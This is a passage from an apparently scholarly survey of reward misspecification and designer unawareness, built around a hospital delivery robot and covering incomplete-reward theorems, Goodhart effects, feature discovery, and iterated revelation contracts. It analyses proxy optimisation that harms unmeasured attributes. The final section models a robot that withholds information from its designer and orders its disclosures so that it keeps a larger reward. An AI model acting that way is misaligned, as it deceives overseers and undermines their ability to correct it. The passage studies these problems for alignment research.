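Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two conditions, continued optimisation of an incomplete reward drives true utility below any given level, whatever method the robot uses and whichever attributes the reward mentions. The first condition is that, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states with true utility of at least u is compact, which here means roughly that it doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Changing the world far enough in any direction is then either impossible or bad. The second condition is that at least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough.

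The proof for u = 5 starts from the state with the most deliveries among all feasible states with a true utility of at least 5, which has d = 13. From there the robot can raise its reward by taking a little more from the laboratory and adding a little more delivery service. The new state has more deliveries than any state worth 5 or more, so it is worth less than 5. A robot that keeps raising its reward will eventually pass d = 13 and stay beyond it. The same argument works for any u, because the feasible states worth at least u form a compact set, which always contains a state with the highest reward.

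Both conditions matter. If the laboratory can never fall more than two weeks behind, the robot stops at d = 12 with a true utility of 8, which is better than the 7.75 it started from. If the limit is four weeks, it ends with a true utility of −2. The first condition fails if each week of laboratory time is always worth exactly one unit of deliveries, so that U = d + q. Every state that uses all the resources is then worth 10, however far the robot goes. As a converse, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that without compactness, some incomplete reward allows the robot to keep raising its score while true utility repeatedly returns to an acceptable level.

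The first condition often holds when attributes have diminishing returns, or when each further unit uses more resources than the last. This seems true of most things people want from an AI system. The second condition is harder to judge, since it depends on how far the robot could change something nobody is measuring.

Later results replace these conditions with statistical ones. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) reviews work on Goodhart's law, according to which a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Strong optimisation stays useful if extreme values are more common in the true goal than in the gap between the reward and that goal. If they are sufficiently more common in the gap, the options with the highest reward are mostly those with the largest errors, and further optimisation does harm. Maier and colleagues judge, but do not prove,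 that the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the gap can grow along any dimension that the reward omits. They also argue that nobody can measure the gap in advance, so showing that extreme errors are common is as hard as showing that they are rare.

### Two remedies and who could use them

The first remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse is a reward that refers to the full state. The robot may raise the attributes in its reward only if it leaves all the others unchanged, so every gain in reward is also a gain in true utility. This restriction can also prevent improvements. In the first row of the table, all the resources are already in use, so a robot that has to keep the laboratory two weeks ahead can't add any deliveries, and utility stays at 7.75.

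The second remedy lets the designer look at the world at regular intervals and either replace the reward or switch the robot off. This alone guarantees nothing, because between two looks the robot could destroy a huge amount of an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in a mentioned one. A designer who follows the maxmin rule would therefore switch it off immediately and get no benefit from it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then assume an efficient robot, which takes from unmentioned attributes only what it can convert into reward.

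With an efficient robot, the designer should reward the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the utility they add per unit of resource. At the start, deliveries have a sensitivity of 1 and the laboratory's schedule about 0.17, so she rewards deliveries. Once the laboratory is a week behind, the schedule's sensitivity is about 1.39, and she should reward catching up instead. Each step raises utility if she checks often enough for the robot's speed. If she checks only each time d has risen by 2, she sees a utility of 9 at d = 10, where deliveries are still the better use of resources, so she keeps rewarding them, and by her next check utility has fallen to 8.

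The two remedies work best together. If the designer rewards only the most and least sensitive attributes at each review, and the robot holds the others fixed, the process converges to the best feasible state.

The model doesn't specify why the attributes are missing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell mention engineering and cognitive limits, but the theorem applies equally to a designer who could not measure the laboratory's progress and to one who had never heard of the laboratory. The model's world has no probabilities, so the theorem doesn't describe risk. Something like ambiguity appears only when the designer has to guard against every path the robot might take.

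The remedies apply to fewer cases than the theorem does. To find the most sensitive attributes, the designer must check all L of them. Periodic updates therefore suit a designer who knows what she left out but cannot fit it all into one reward. A designer who is unaware of the laboratory would see deliveries climb from 8 to 14 and renew the same reward at each review. The reviews would help her only if they made her aware of the laboratory, for instance because its staff complained.

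A designer might not even schedule reviews of the objective. Dekel and colleagues observe that short-term contracts have an advantage because people can foresee the near future more easily than the distant future. But somebody who gave every unforeseen contingency probability zero would see no such advantage. A designer who doesn't suspect that anything is missing would likewise see only the effort a review takes, so she needs at least awareness of unawareness to schedule one.

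The full-state remedy lets the designer tell the robot to leave everything else as it is without being able to list everything else, but it depends on what the robot's model includes. If the model includes the laboratory's schedule, the remedy protects the laboratory even though the designer has never thought of it. If the model lacks the schedule too, the robot cannot hold it constant.

### Missing criteria and missing states

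In the two-attribute example, every state includes the laboratory's delay, and the robot may predict it perfectly. But the reward lacks a criterion, a respect in which one result can be better than another. Sasaki (2022), in *Unawareness of decision criteria in multicriteria games*, studies players who judge results by several criteria and may be unaware of some of them.

An action is weakly Pareto optimal if no alternative is better on every criterion. For a robot that cares about both speed and the laboratory, the short route is better for speed and the long route is better for the laboratory, so both are weakly Pareto optimal. If the robot is unaware of the laboratory criterion, only the short route is. Sasaki proves a general version for games, in which players repeatedly eliminate actions that are never Pareto optimal. Unawareness of criteria can shrink the set of surviving actions but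 never enlarge it.

This result does not hold for the strong version of the test, which also rules out an action if an alternative is better on one criterion and equal on the rest. Suppose two corridors are equally fast, but using one of them disturbs the laboratory. A robot aware of both criteria would rule out that corridor. A robot unaware of the laboratory would rate the corridors equally and might use either, so missing criteria can hide an option's harms as well as its benefits.

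A more accurate model can supply a missing state but not a missing criterion, as in the earlier case where only the designer is unaware. The theorem about missing attributes concerns missing criteria. It shows why making the robot more capable doesn't solve the problem, since a more capable robot can move further down the table.

### When indescribable contingencies do no harm

By contrast, the irrelevance theorem in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* shows that nothing is lost when people can't describe the physical details in advance, if they can forecast their payoffs. They can write a contract that specifies payoffs and fill in the physical details once they know them. The main difficulty is that each party may gain by misreporting what the result is worth.

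Maskin's *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (2002) gives a simple version. A seller does research that determines how valuable a good will be to a buyer, while the buyer develops a part that will make the good cheaper to produce. When they sign the contract, neither can describe the good or the part. Later they both know the good's value and cost, but a court cannot verify either. The contract requires the buyer to announce the value and the seller to announce the cost. The price rises with both, so the buyer is tempted to understate the value.

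Suppose the good is worth 10 to the buyer, who announces 7. If the seller challenges this, the buyer pays the seller a fine and chooses between no trade and buying the good for 8. Someone who valued it at 7 would prefer no trade, while someone who values it at 10 would buy, so buying shows that the announcement was false. If the buyer had told the truth, the challenge would fail and the seller would pay twice the fine to a third party. With large enough fines, both parties tell the truth and nobody challenges. The price rises by one for each extra unit of value, so the seller gets the full benefit of better research and does the right amount of it. The parties do as well as if they could have described the good from the start.

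Even for people who forecast their payoffs perfectly, the theorem holds only if they can rule out renegotiation or are averse to risk. The events they cannot describe must also reveal nothing extra about anyone's earlier actions. In one example from *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, a widget comes out blue if the worker made an effort and red if he didn't. Nobody cares about the colour, but a contract that mentioned it could reward effort directly and insure the worker against bad luck with the widget's quality. If nobody foresees the colours, the worker has to bear some of that risk. A robot's logs might similarly contain a trace that separates careful trips from lucky ones, but a designer who doesn't know what to look for can't base rewards on it.

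If the parties are unaware of some possibilities, we can no longer assume that they can put probabilities on their payoffs. Maskin concedes that it may be too much to expect people to foresee their payoffs in this way. A designer who has never imagined anything going wrong in the corridor will write down a payoff of 10 for every trip.

The premise that everybody knows the payoffs afterwards is also doubtful for AI systems. The buyer in Maskin's example knows what the good is worth by the time the contract requires an announcement. A designer who sees only a log of completed deliveries doesn't know that one of them was worth −20, so she can't report it. Any plan to leave an objective vague and settle the details later works only if somebody notices the details when they arise.

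### Misspecification as a failed expectation

The missing-attributes model measures a reward against the designer's true utility function, whereas Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, measure it against what she expects the robot to do. On their account, a designer starts with outcomes she wants and picks a reward she believes will produce them. Her choice depends on her beliefs about what the robot can do, what its actions lead to and how it will plan.

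Their definition has three parts:

- An expectation is a limit on how often the robot should be in a certain set of states, with later visits counting for less. For example, it should never be in a state where it has hit somebody.
- A reward is "human-sufficient" if every plan that the designer thinks the robot might choose would meet all her expectations, assuming the world works as she believes.
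- A human-sufficient reward is misspecified if at least one plan that is optimal for the robot in its own model of the task violates at least one expectation.

Mechergui and Sreedharan give an example with two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. The designer has mixed them up, so she rewards the robot for pressing the unsafe switch, expecting it to reach the safe state. A reward for pressing the safe switch would look wrong to her, since she believes that switch leads to the unsafe state. No reward can therefore both look right to her and produce the outcome she wants. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that it makes no sense to look for a single true reward function that holds in both her model and the robot's. Instead, her expectations carry over from one model to the other.

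The example depends on their definition of rewards, which attaches each reward to a state and the action taken there. The robot takes no actions in an end state, so it can receive no reward there. If the designer could reward arrival at the safe state directly, the same reward would work in both models. The theorem is therefore less informative about designers who can score outcomes than about those who can score only the steps towards them.

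The definition covers false beliefs better than it covers unawareness. Mechergui and Sreedharan note that a designer may leave out a state because she wrongly thinks it impossible, such as the robot jumping onto a table. She still has an expectation about that state, which the robot can violate. But a designer who has never conceived of the robot spoiling an experiment has no expectation about it. Mechergui and Sreedharan's framework allows her model to be a coarser version of the robot's, so "delivery made" in her model could cover both harmless and harmful trips in the robot's. If she expects only that the robot makes its deliveries, a robot that ruins an experiment on every trip meets her expectations, and her reward is correctly specified under this definition.

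The theorem about missing attributes implies the opposite, because true utility falls whether or not she has thought of the laboratory. Testing the reward against the expectations she would form if she were told about experiments could reconcile the two. That would bring the definition closer to what most people mean by a misspecified reward, but nobody could apply the test before learning what she had missed.

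### Do these models teach anything about AI?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks decades of economic research on unreliable agents should reassure people about AI. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, he responds to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who fears that AI systems pursuing easily measured goals will gradually take control of society away from people. Hanson replies that economists usually model agents as perfectly rational and still find only modest losses for those who hire them. He suggests that a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers is not obviously worse off if the candidates are cleverer. On this view, anyone who thinks AI is radically different has to show why.

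Standard principal-agent models are weak evidence on this point, however, because they usually assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. *Incentives for Unaware Agents* (von Thadden and Zhao, 2012) introduced unawareness into the theory, but in its model the agent may not know all of her possible actions. The worry about AI is mostly the reverse, that the system will find an action its designer never considered.

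Economists could also model a principal who is unaware of a harmful action available to the agent, but critics doubt that they would learn much from it. If a modeller assumes that the action is profitable for the agent and that the principal is unaware of it, it follows immediately that the agent takes the action and the principal suffers. This assumes that designers will overlook something disastrous, which is the point in dispute. Modellers would also have to guess which actions a very capable system might discover. Hanson replies that models can be useful even when their conclusions follow quickly, as the model of supply and demand is, and that ordinary working relationships surely contain plenty of unawareness already.

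Some of the results are hard to predict without a formal model, though the critics are right that the simplest cases are obvious, such as a robot with no concept of experiments taking the short corridor. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that attributes are missing, but that assumption alone doesn't determine whether optimisation does harm. In the hospital example, the outcome depends on whether the laboratory can fall two weeks behind or four. Their analysis also shows that periodic updates are valuable only if the robot is efficient rather than wasteful. In *Incorporating Unawareness into Contract Theory*, an insurer knows of contingencies that its customer cannot foresee, and could mention them in the contract. In some equilibria it strategically leaves them out, a result that the model derives from the insurer's incentives rather than assumes.

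Hanson's point about ordinary relationships is fair, but the theorem suggests one reason experience with people may not carry over to AI systems. A human agent rarely drives a neglected attribute to its lowest possible level, for the same reasons that a human mover walks around the vase. In the hospital table, most human agents would stop somewhere in the first three rows, where the losses are small. The modest losses that economists find with human agents therefore don't rule out very large losses from a system that optimises the same incomplete objective much harder.

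None of these models can be used to estimate how often designers overlook something serious. That requires evidence about actual reward functions, including how far the neglected attributes fell before anybody noticed.

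## Finding what the agent's model lacks

Suppose the designer has included the penalty for spoiled experiments, so that a trip that spoils one scores −20. Before each trip, the hospital robot could ask the laboratory's staff whether using the corridor would spoil an experiment. If they always answer correctly, the robot can take the long route, which scores 6, when they say yes, and the short route, which scores 10, when they say no. The value of the question is the robot's expected score with the answer minus its expected score without it.

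### What one question is worth

Under risk, with a 0.1 probability of spoiling an experiment, the robot's expected value is 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.6 with the answer and 7 without it. The answer adds 2.6, so the robot should ask when the loss from asking is less than 2.6.

Under ambiguity, the robot knows only that the probability p is between 0.05 and 0.30. With the answer, it expects 10 − 4p, which is 8.8 in the worst case, when p is 0.30. Without the answer, it follows the maxmin rule and takes the long route, which gives it 6. The question is therefore worth 8.8 − 6 = 2.8.

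An unaware robot expects 10 from the short route whatever the staff say. It believes no answer would change its choice, so it values the question at zero.

| How the robot treats the experiment | Without the answer | With the answer | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk: probability 0.1 | 7 | 9.6 | 2.6 |
| Ambiguity: 0.05 to 0.30, maxmin rule | 6 | 8.8 | 2.8 |
| Unawareness | 10 | 10 | 0 |

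The unaware robot may have the most to gain from asking. If the true probability is 0.3, accurate answers would raise the average value of its trips from 1 to 8.8. Awareness alone would add 5, because a robot that knew the true probability would switch to the long route, and the answers would add the other 2.8. *The value of information and the value of awareness* (Quiggin, 2016) defines these two values in general and proves that their sum is constant, so information is worth less when awareness is worth more.

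A true answer can even make an unaware robot worse off. For example, the robot might usually take the long route because it expects the corridor to be blocked. If a porter truthfully tells it that the corridor is clear, it takes the short route. If three in ten of those trips spoil an experiment, the porter's answer lowers the robot's score by 5 points on average. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) describes the standard result that, under a broad range of conditions, rational agents should expect to do at least as well by getting information before they act. The example is consistent with this result because the robot did expect to do better. *The value of information under unawareness* (Galanis, 2015) shows that information can harm even an agent that has correct probabilities for every event it is aware of and understands its actions and payoffs.

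A robot can decide whether to ask about experiments by estimating the benefit of asking, but if it has never conceived of experiments, something other than its own estimate has to prompt it to ask.

### Questions about features already on the list

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies robots that learn a reward function from demonstrations. In its example, a person shows a robot how to carry coffee across a table. She keeps the cup upright every time, but passes a laptop at varying distances. She may not care about the laptop, or she may care but have been concentrating on the cup. In the paper's model, a feature's influence on her behaviour is proportional to how much she cares about it times how much she attends to it. This product is close to zero in both cases, so the robot can't tell from the demonstrations which explanation is right.

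The robot looks for features that varied a lot between demonstrations. It judges what counts as a lot using simulations in which the demonstrator either pursues or ignores a feature. It then tells the person something like "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and asks for more demonstrations. In tests, the robot recovered people's rewards significantly better with these targeted requests than with random questions or by passively collecting more data. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of detection and resolves the uncertainty by asking people about their preferences.

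Both methods assume that the robot already has a list of candidate features. They determine how much each one matters, which resembles the philosopher Isaac Levi's account of inquiry into values as finding the relative weights of a fixed set. The hospital robot can notice that "distance from the laboratory" varied, and ask about it, only if that feature is on its list, because otherwise it never calculates the variation.

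A longer list of features would help, and a language model can write one from a description of the task. But the number of combinations the robot has to compare doubles with each added feature, and questions about irrelevant features waste people's time. Merker and colleagues therefore use a language model to favour features that people are likely to care about. If the model wrongly rates a feature as irrelevant, people may never get the chance to correct the mistake.

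### Exploring for unknown actions

*MDPs with Unawareness*, by Halpern, Rong and Saxena, gives the agent a special "explore" action. The agent knows that it may be missing some actions, and exploring sometimes reveals one. Let D(j, t) be the probability that the t-th attempt succeeds after t − 1 failures, when j actions remain undiscovered. What the agent can learn depends on the sum

D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + …

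If the sum is infinite, an agent can learn to do almost as well as if it had known every action from the start, with a probability as close to one as we like. If the sum is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, no algorithm can guarantee this.

Suppose the hospital has one route that the robot hasn't discovered, and the chance of finding it on the t-th attempt is 1/(t + 1)². The chances are then 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which have a finite sum. The probability that the robot still hasn't found the route after t attempts is

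(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × … × (1 − 1/(t + 1)²) = (t + 2) / (2(t + 1)),

which always exceeds one half. The robot could know that exactly one route is missing, and even what that route is worth, and still have less than an even chance of ever finding it. If each attempt instead succeeds with probability 1/(t + 1), the sum is infinite. The probability of failing t times in a row is then 1/(t + 1), so 99 attempts are enough for a 99% chance of success.

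The sum also determines how long learning takes. If the sum over the first T attempts grows at least as fast as the logarithm of T, the agent can learn in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size and the required accuracy. If the sum grows only like the logarithm of the logarithm of T, learning can take exponential time. Halpern and colleagues give the example of learning to fly a helicopter by testing randomly chosen control inputs. With a finite number of possible inputs, the chance of finding a useful one stays constant, so learning is fast. Someone searching for a mathematical proof may instead become more doubtful that one exists with every failure.

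The URMAX algorithm adapts a standard method in which the agent assumes that actions it hasn't tried enough give the highest possible reward, so it has a reason to try them. URMAX also limits how many times the agent explores in each state. The agent doesn't need to know how many states or actions there are, since it can start with low guesses and raise them. But it needs to know the discovery probabilities, and it is hard to see how an agent would know its chance of discovering something it can't describe.

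The method also relies on the reward to show whether a discovery is good. While exploring, the hospital robot might find a service lift that makes deliveries faster. If the reward counted only deliveries, the robot would earn more by using the lift even if patients were waiting for it.

### Asking when advice or rewards conflict

In *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, Innes and Lascarides let an agent discover missing variables by asking an expert. Three kinds of event can expand what the agent is aware of:

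- **Advice about a better action.** If the agent has been doing badly enough for long enough, the expert tells it that another action would have been better in the last step. The agent may never have heard of that action.
- **Conflicting advice.** If two pieces of advice contradict each other in situations that look identical to the agent, it asks which variable differed between them.
- **Unexplained rewards.** If no reward function over the variables it knows can fit the rewards it has received, it asks which other variable affects the reward.

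Suppose the hospital robot's model records only whether the corridor is clear. On Monday the expert says the short route would have been better than the long one, and on Tuesday she says the opposite. The corridor was clear on both days, so the robot can't follow both pieces of advice. It asks what was different, and the expert replies that an experiment was running on Tuesday. The robot could ask a similar question if one trip through the clear corridor scored 10 and the next scored −20.

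The robot asks either question because its model can't fit the evidence. It doesn't need a concept of experiments, and it doesn't estimate how useful the answer would be. The expert needs to name only one missing variable to resolve the conflict, and later conflicts can reveal others.

When the agent learns of a new variable, it keeps much of what it has learned. It assigns some probability to models that include the variable and keeps the relative odds of the older models unchanged, as in Karni and Vierø's rule. It also initially assumes that the new variable doesn't affect how good a state is. The same projection would leave the hospital robot indifferent to experiments, but this agent keeps receiving true rewards, which correct the assumption.

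Innes and Lascarides prove that the agent's average loss, compared with the best possible behaviour, eventually falls to or below the level the expert tolerates. The theorem requires every variable to affect which action is best in at least one situation. It also requires a cooperative expert who never makes mistakes and knows the whole problem.

On both standard problems used to test the method, the agent reached the best behaviour faster than a version that started again after every discovery. In the smaller problem, a robot buys coffee for its owner and gets wet if it goes out in the rain without an umbrella. At first it knows only how to move and whether its owner has coffee, although the full problem has six variables and four actions. In the larger problem, a factory agent shapes, paints and joins parts, and there are 774,144 combinations of state and action.

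With a more tolerant expert, the coffee robot never learned that it could pick up an umbrella. It did well enough without one, so the expert had no reason to interrupt. Missing that action does little harm here, but the guarantee covers only average losses. An accident that loses the robot 1,000 points and happens once in 100,000 trips adds 0.01 to the average loss per trip, so an expert who judged the robot by its average might never mention the danger.

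The question about rewards also depends on the assumption that identical states always give identical rewards. A robot that treats rewards as partly random could attribute an occasional −20 to chance. It would learn that the corridor is worth 7 on average and would have no reason to ask what the bad trips had in common.

### Corrections that no hypothesis explains

People can also reveal a gap in a robot's model by correcting the robot. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) studies a robot arm that learns from people's pushes. Its hypothesis space, the set of reward functions it can consider, consists of weighted combinations of a few features, such as how high it holds a cup above the table. Suppose a person pushes the arm away from her body, but the features don't include distance from people. If the push also lowers the cup, an ordinary learning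 robot infers that she wants the cup kept closer to the table.

The robot can check for this mistake by asking whether a smaller push would have changed its known features by the same amount. If so, the person was probably trying to change something else. Bobu and colleagues measure how well the robot's features explain the push by

β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)),

where u is the person's push, u\* is the smallest push with the same effect on the known features, and k is the number of dimensions in which she can push. Suppose there are two dimensions and height is the only known feature. A push of 3 units down and 1 sideways has a squared size of 10, while 3 units straight down would have had a squared size of 9, so β̂ = 2 / (2 × 1) = 1. With 3 units down and 4 sideways, the squared size is 25 and β̂ = 2 / (2 × 16), or about 0.06. The robot has much less reason to interpret this second push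 as being about height.

The robot then estimates the probability that the push concerned a feature it knows. It changes its weights by nearly the full amount if this probability is close to one, and hardly at all if it is close to zero.

Twelve people each pushed a robot arm to correct a particular feature, and the researchers then varied which features the robot's model included. β̂ was significantly higher when the model included the feature the person meant to correct. Pushes meant to correct a missing feature still noticeably changed the known ones, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned incorrectly from some of them.

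In a second study, 12 participants corrected a robot arm that carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. The robot's model included the relevant feature in only half of the tasks. When the feature was missing, the cautious method left the robot's behaviour significantly closer to what participants were supposed to teach it; otherwise, the two methods performed about equally well. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the cautious method, but were no more likely to say that the robot had completed the task as they wanted. The method kept the robot from making wrong inferences about the table, but couldn't teach it about the cup's angle.

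A low β̂ therefore gives a robot something like awareness of unawareness, because it is evidence that the robot's features leave something out but doesn't identify what is missing. The natural next step would be for the robot to ask an open question, such as "What did you want me to change?"

The signal can also miss a gap when a known feature happens to correlate with the missing one. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, asked 12 people to move the arm while keeping a cup of coffee away from their bodies. The robot had no feature for this. From one starting position, some of the paths also stayed well away from a laptop, which was among the robot's features, and the robot inferred from these paths with high confidence that people wanted to protect the laptop.

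The opposite mistake occurred with a feature the robot did have, the cup's distance from the table. According to the robot's formula, the best demonstration would have lowered the cup immediately to just above the table and kept it there. Most people lowered it gradually, so the robot's features seemed to explain single demonstrations poorly even though none was missing.

A larger hypothesis space makes gaps harder to notice, because some reward function will fit almost any single push or demonstration. Bobu and colleagues conclude that the robot then needs many varied examples, because a single wrong hypothesis is unlikely to explain them all. A more flexible reward model may therefore include more of what people want, but it can also fit a wrong explanation to the data more easily.

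### When people had fewer options than the robot assumes

A robot can model every relevant feature and still misunderstand a person because it is wrong about the options she was choosing from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper packet that contains more. A robot that assumes she saw both packets will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

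They simulated several versions of this mistake on four grids, where a robot had to infer how much a person disliked lava and long journeys. The table gives the average reward the robot lost by being wrong about the person's options, so negative numbers are gains. The "best option" is the best one on either the person's real list or the robot's assumed list.

| Could the person choose the best option? | Options the robot assumed she had | Average loss |
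|---|---|---|
| Yes | Only some of her real options | 0.04 |
| Yes | All of her real options, plus others | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some of her real options, plus others | −0.001 |
| No | All of her real options, plus others | 0.23 |
| No | Some of her real options, plus others | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so the mistake often did no harm, but the largest loss in the last row was almost 25. The person has only bad paths to choose from, and picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list contains that path along with shorter ones that cross less lava. Her choice therefore looks like the worst available, and the robot infers that she likes lava and long journeys, when she actually dislikes both.

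Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming that people have many options, since this makes the case in the last row less likely. The peanut example shows that this advice isn't always safe. The robot assumed that the shopper had all of her real options plus one more, and it still reached the wrong conclusion because she had noticed only the worse of the two packets.

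A person's unawareness can mislead a robot in a similar way. Suppose the hospital robot knows that one corridor trip in ten spoils an experiment, but doesn't know how much this matters to the designer. It watches her take the short route. A designer who knew the risk would do this only if her penalty for a spoiled experiment were below 30 points, so the robot concludes that experiments aren't very important to her. But if she has never heard of the experiments, her choice is no evidence about the penalty.

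Some mistakes in a robot's list of a person's options are easy to detect. If she does something that isn't on the list, the robot can detect the error and fall back on a safe default. The damaging mistakes are those where her choice is on the list and so doesn't reveal the error.

### Language models that propose missing features

Researchers now use language models to add features that a robot's designers left out. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents a system called FLEX, which changes a robot's list of features after a person corrects it in words. Suppose somebody says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model first checks whether the existing features cover the complaint. If not, it adds distance from the laptop and writes the code to calculate it. It then infers the person's likely goal and may broaden the feature to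 cover phones and other electronics. Finally, it removes features it classifies as irrelevant, such as distance from a wooden bowl. The robot learns from demonstrations how much weight to give each remaining feature.

In a simple navigation task where the list needed all three kinds of change, FLEX scored 0.99 on a scale from 0 (the worst path) to 1 (the best). An earlier method that only adds features scored 0.69, and the same language model scored 0.78 when it rewrote the whole list in one step. In simulations of a robot arm, FLEX learned what the person wanted after one or two corrections. Twelve people who typed their own corrections rated FLEX significantly better than the earlier method at understanding their intentions and avoiding unintended consequences.

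Broadening is the most interesting step because it can protect things nobody mentioned. If somebody told the hospital robot to keep away from the laboratory during experiments, a language model might extend this to operating theatres. But FLEX relies on the language model's common sense, which works for widely shared preferences and fails for personal or surprising ones. A feature that FLEX removes as irrelevant might also matter later in a different room.

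FLEX also needs a person to notice that something is wrong. The user study made this easy by showing participants the robot's path next to the one they were supposed to want, as did the second study of people pushing a robot arm. These experiments tested how well people and robots could fix a visible problem, not whether people would have spotted it.

*GRACE* (2025) uses demonstrations instead of spoken corrections. A language model writes a reward function as code, then repeatedly revises it to explain experts' behaviour. Early on, the model creates many new components, so the search isn't confined to a fixed list of features. In tests on BabyAI, a set of grid worlds with written instructions, *GRACE* recovered the underlying rewards accurately. The demonstrations still have to contain the relevant evidence. If the hospital's staff used the corridor only on days without experiments, a reward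 that ignores experiments would explain everything they did.

### When nothing prompts a question

All these ways of finding a gap can fail together. Suppose the hospital robot's reward counts only deliveries, the designer has never heard of the experiments, and the laboratory hasn't connected its ruined samples with the robot. Exploring reveals new routes, but the robot scores them by their deliveries. The rewards never conflict, because every trip through the corridor earns 10. The designer has no better action to recommend and no reason to push the robot or complain. Without a complaint, FLEX has no input. The robot is in a steady state, in which nothing it observes contradicts its model.

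A robot that suspects its model is incomplete could ask an open question, such as "Is there anything about this corridor I should know?" If it gives an unspecified surprise a probability of 0.1 and a value of −20, it values the short route at 7. A reliable warning before each trip would then be worth 2.6, the same as it is to the robot that knows the odds. But the person who answers has to guess which facts the robot lacks. The designer would say there was nothing to know, so the robot has to reach somebody in the laboratory who is also willing to tell it, and an expert with interests of her own might not be willing.

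The designer could also make the robot ask whenever it starts using a new corridor, whatever it expects to gain from asking. Suppose each question takes 2 points off the score, and one corridor in fifty hides a danger like the laboratory, where three trips in ten do damage. Finding one such corridor then takes 50 questions on average, or 100 points. Once the robot knows about the danger, it switches to the long route and gains 5 points per trip, so it recovers the 100 points after 20 trips that would otherwise have used that corridor. To set such a rule, the designer needs to know roughly how common and how harmful the dangers tend to be, but not what they are.

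## Getting a better-informed agent to disclose what the designer missed

Sometimes the robot has the information the designer lacks. It has recorded that one corridor trip in ten spoils an experiment, while she has never heard of the laboratory. Economists study the same problem in cases where an employer hires an expert who knows of options or dangers the employer hasn't conceived of.

The designer can't get the robot to disclose what she missed by adding a term to its objective. To promise ten points for a warning about experiments, or to ask about them, she would already have to know that they exist. She could ask an open question, but the robot may do better by not answering it fully, because the answer changes what she will accept.

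Suppose the robot earns 10 points for each trip by the short route and 6 by the long one, whatever happens in the laboratory. The designer knows from past results that the short route is worth 7 to her on average and the long one 6, so she lets the robot use the short route, though she doesn't know what explains these averages. If the robot tells her about the experiments, she will order it to take the long route whenever one is running. Her average will then rise from 7 to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6, but the robot's will fall from 10 to 9.6, so a robot that maximises its reward and can predict her reaction will not tell her.

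### Revealing in rounds

Piermont (2024), in *Iterated Revelation*, proposes a procedure that removes this reason for silence by letting the expert veto changes:

1. The decision maker proposes a contract, using only what he can already describe. This is the fallback.
2. The expert may reveal something new, such as an unfamiliar action or a distinction between two situations. If she reveals nothing, the procedure ends and the fallback takes effect.
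3. After a revelation, the decision maker proposes another contract, which can refer to what he has just learned.
4. If the expert accepts, the new contract becomes the fallback and they return to step 2. If she rejects it, the procedure ends and the old fallback takes effect.

The decision maker can explain all of this in advance, because he promises only that the current contract will stand unless the expert agrees to replace it. He never has to describe anything before the expert has revealed it.

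An example with a third option for the robot, a service lift, shows how the rounds work. Using the lift earns the robot 14 points because it is fast, but it is worth only 5 to the designer because patients have to wait. In this example, the designer doesn't yet know about the short route.

| Round | The robot reveals | The designer proposes | Value to her | Value to the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
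| Start | – | Always the long route | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | The short route | Always the short route | 7 | 10 |
| 2 | The experiments | The lift while an experiment is running, otherwise the short route | 9.5 | 10.4 |
| 3 | Nothing | – | 9.5 | 10.4 |

In round 2 the designer would rather send the robot by the long route during experiments, which would give her 9.6 points per trip. The robot would reject that rule, because it would also get 9.6 and can keep 10 by refusing. She offers the lift instead, which gives her 0.1 points less per trip than the long route would, but 2.5 more than she got before the robot told her.

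The robot does better by revealing the short route before the experiments, which leaves it with 10.4 points. If it had revealed both together, the designer would have had to beat only its original 6 points, and she could have proposed the rule worth 9.6 to each of them. The broker in one of Piermont's examples does the same, telling an investor about a new asset before explaining how exchange rates affect it. The decision maker concedes such gains because he cannot describe his options himself.

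The veto works because an expert can always act like somebody who knows less, but can't describe what she has never conceived of. No scheme that relies on voluntary disclosure can therefore make an expert worse off for knowing more. Piermont writes this condition as

if t′ ⊆ t, then V(f(t′)) ≤ V(f(t)),

where t is the set of contracts that an expert can describe, f(t) is the contract she ends up with, and V is its value to her. The rule that sends the robot by the long route during experiments breaks the condition, because a robot that knew about the experiments would get 9.6 and one that didn't would get 10. Piermont also proves the converse, that a suitable version of the procedure can reach every outcome that meets the condition. If an expert gets exactly the same value either way, however, she may reveal what she knows or keep it to herself. To guarantee one particular outcome, the decision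 maker has to make her strictly better off whenever revealing more changes the contract.

The decision maker could try to concede less by opening with terms the expert dislikes, so that she would accept little in later rounds. But if she has nothing more to reveal, he is left with poor terms. Piermont shows that a decision maker who wants to maximize his worst-case outcome should make each proposal as if it were the last, choosing the contract that is best for him among those the expert would accept. This rule suits an unaware designer, who doesn't have to guess what might come next. The proposals in the table follow it.

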